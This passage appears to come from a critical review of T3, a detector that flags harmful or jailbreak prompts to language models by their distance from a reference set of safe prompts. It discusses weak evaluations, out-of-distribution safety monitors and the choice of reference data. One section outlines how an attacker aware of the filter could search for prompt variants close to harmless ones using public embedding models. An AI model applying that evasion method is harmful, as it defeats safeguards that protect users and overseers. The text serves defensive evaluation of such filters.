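Those two statistics account for much of T3's performance. When Ganguly and colleagues removed them, the error rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35% on the four benchmarks they checked. Every attack test they describe used at least dozens of harmful prompts of the same kind. T3 might do considerably worse in real use, where attacks are rare. A test with one attack among thousands of harmless prompts would show whether it does.

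### Attackers who know about the filter

None of the attacks in these tests was designed to get past T3. The closest was HILL, which rewrites harmful requests as questions from someone who wants to learn. T3 apparently missed only 2 of 46 HILL prompts, with an AUROC of 98%. Ganguly and colleagues present this as robustness to attacks designed to evade this kind of detection, but HILL's designers built it to exploit models' helpfulness and had no access to T3's scores. HILL prompts also share a recognizable style, so T3 could have detected the style rather than the harmful purpose.

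An attacker who knew about T3 could write many versions of a request and keep those closest to acceptable prompts. The embedding models and the main reference collections are public, so the attacker could do this on their own computer. Mura and colleagues' LatentBreak uses a similar search, choosing synonyms that bring a model's internal state closer to its state for harmless requests. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an adapted attack that broke another detector based on internal representations. These results don't prove that T3 would fail, but they are good reasons not to rely on its scores against attackers who weren't trying to evade it.

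One possible improvement is to separate a request's goal from its framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) does this using a model's internal representations, then compares the framing with that of harmless prompts. This could expose an elaborate role-play, but it would be less useful when the framing is common, such as a student asking for an explanation.

### Honest requests outside the reference set

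Any filter of this kind also treats rare requests as suspicious. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a safety classifier on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including jailbreaks and deception. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the classifier caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding a detector that measures how far a conversation's internal representation lies from those of safe training conversations raised the average to 44.8%, and the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7%.

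The combination also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. This detector isn't T3, but it also assumes that unfamiliar inputs are suspect. The 1% false-alarm rate didn't reflect this problem because it was set using only familiar kinds of conversations.

Feng and colleagues reduced the rate to 7.6% by adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. Ganguly and colleagues took a similar approach on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. With 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts as the reference set, T3's AUROC was 93.4%. Developers can evidently teach a filter to accept unusual requests by collecting enough examples, but someone first has to notice that the filter is turning those users away.

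Choosing a reference set also means deciding what people may ask. A hospital might include questions about fatal drug doses while a school might leave them out, and measuring a prompt's distance from the reference set can't show which choice is right. Developers may also find it hard to keep out what they have decided to exclude. Ganguly and colleagues describe their main reference set as free of harmful and toxic examples, yet their appendix lists hh-rlhf among its sources. In a separate experiment, they treated the preferred answers in hh-rlhf as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Every method they tried did about as well as guessing, which they blamed on profanity and other toxic content in the supposedly safe answers.

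The tests also depend on similar judgments. On WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if its label said either "harmful" or "adversarial", so T3 was expected to flag harmless questions phrased like jailbreaks. That choice is debatable, because it might count a novelist's request for help with a scene in which a character breaks the rules as harmful.

Some requests are acceptable from one person and dangerous from another. A locksmith and a burglar can type the same question about a lock, and the two prompts will have the same embedding. If the developer adds the question to the reference set to help the locksmith, the filter will accept it from the burglar too.
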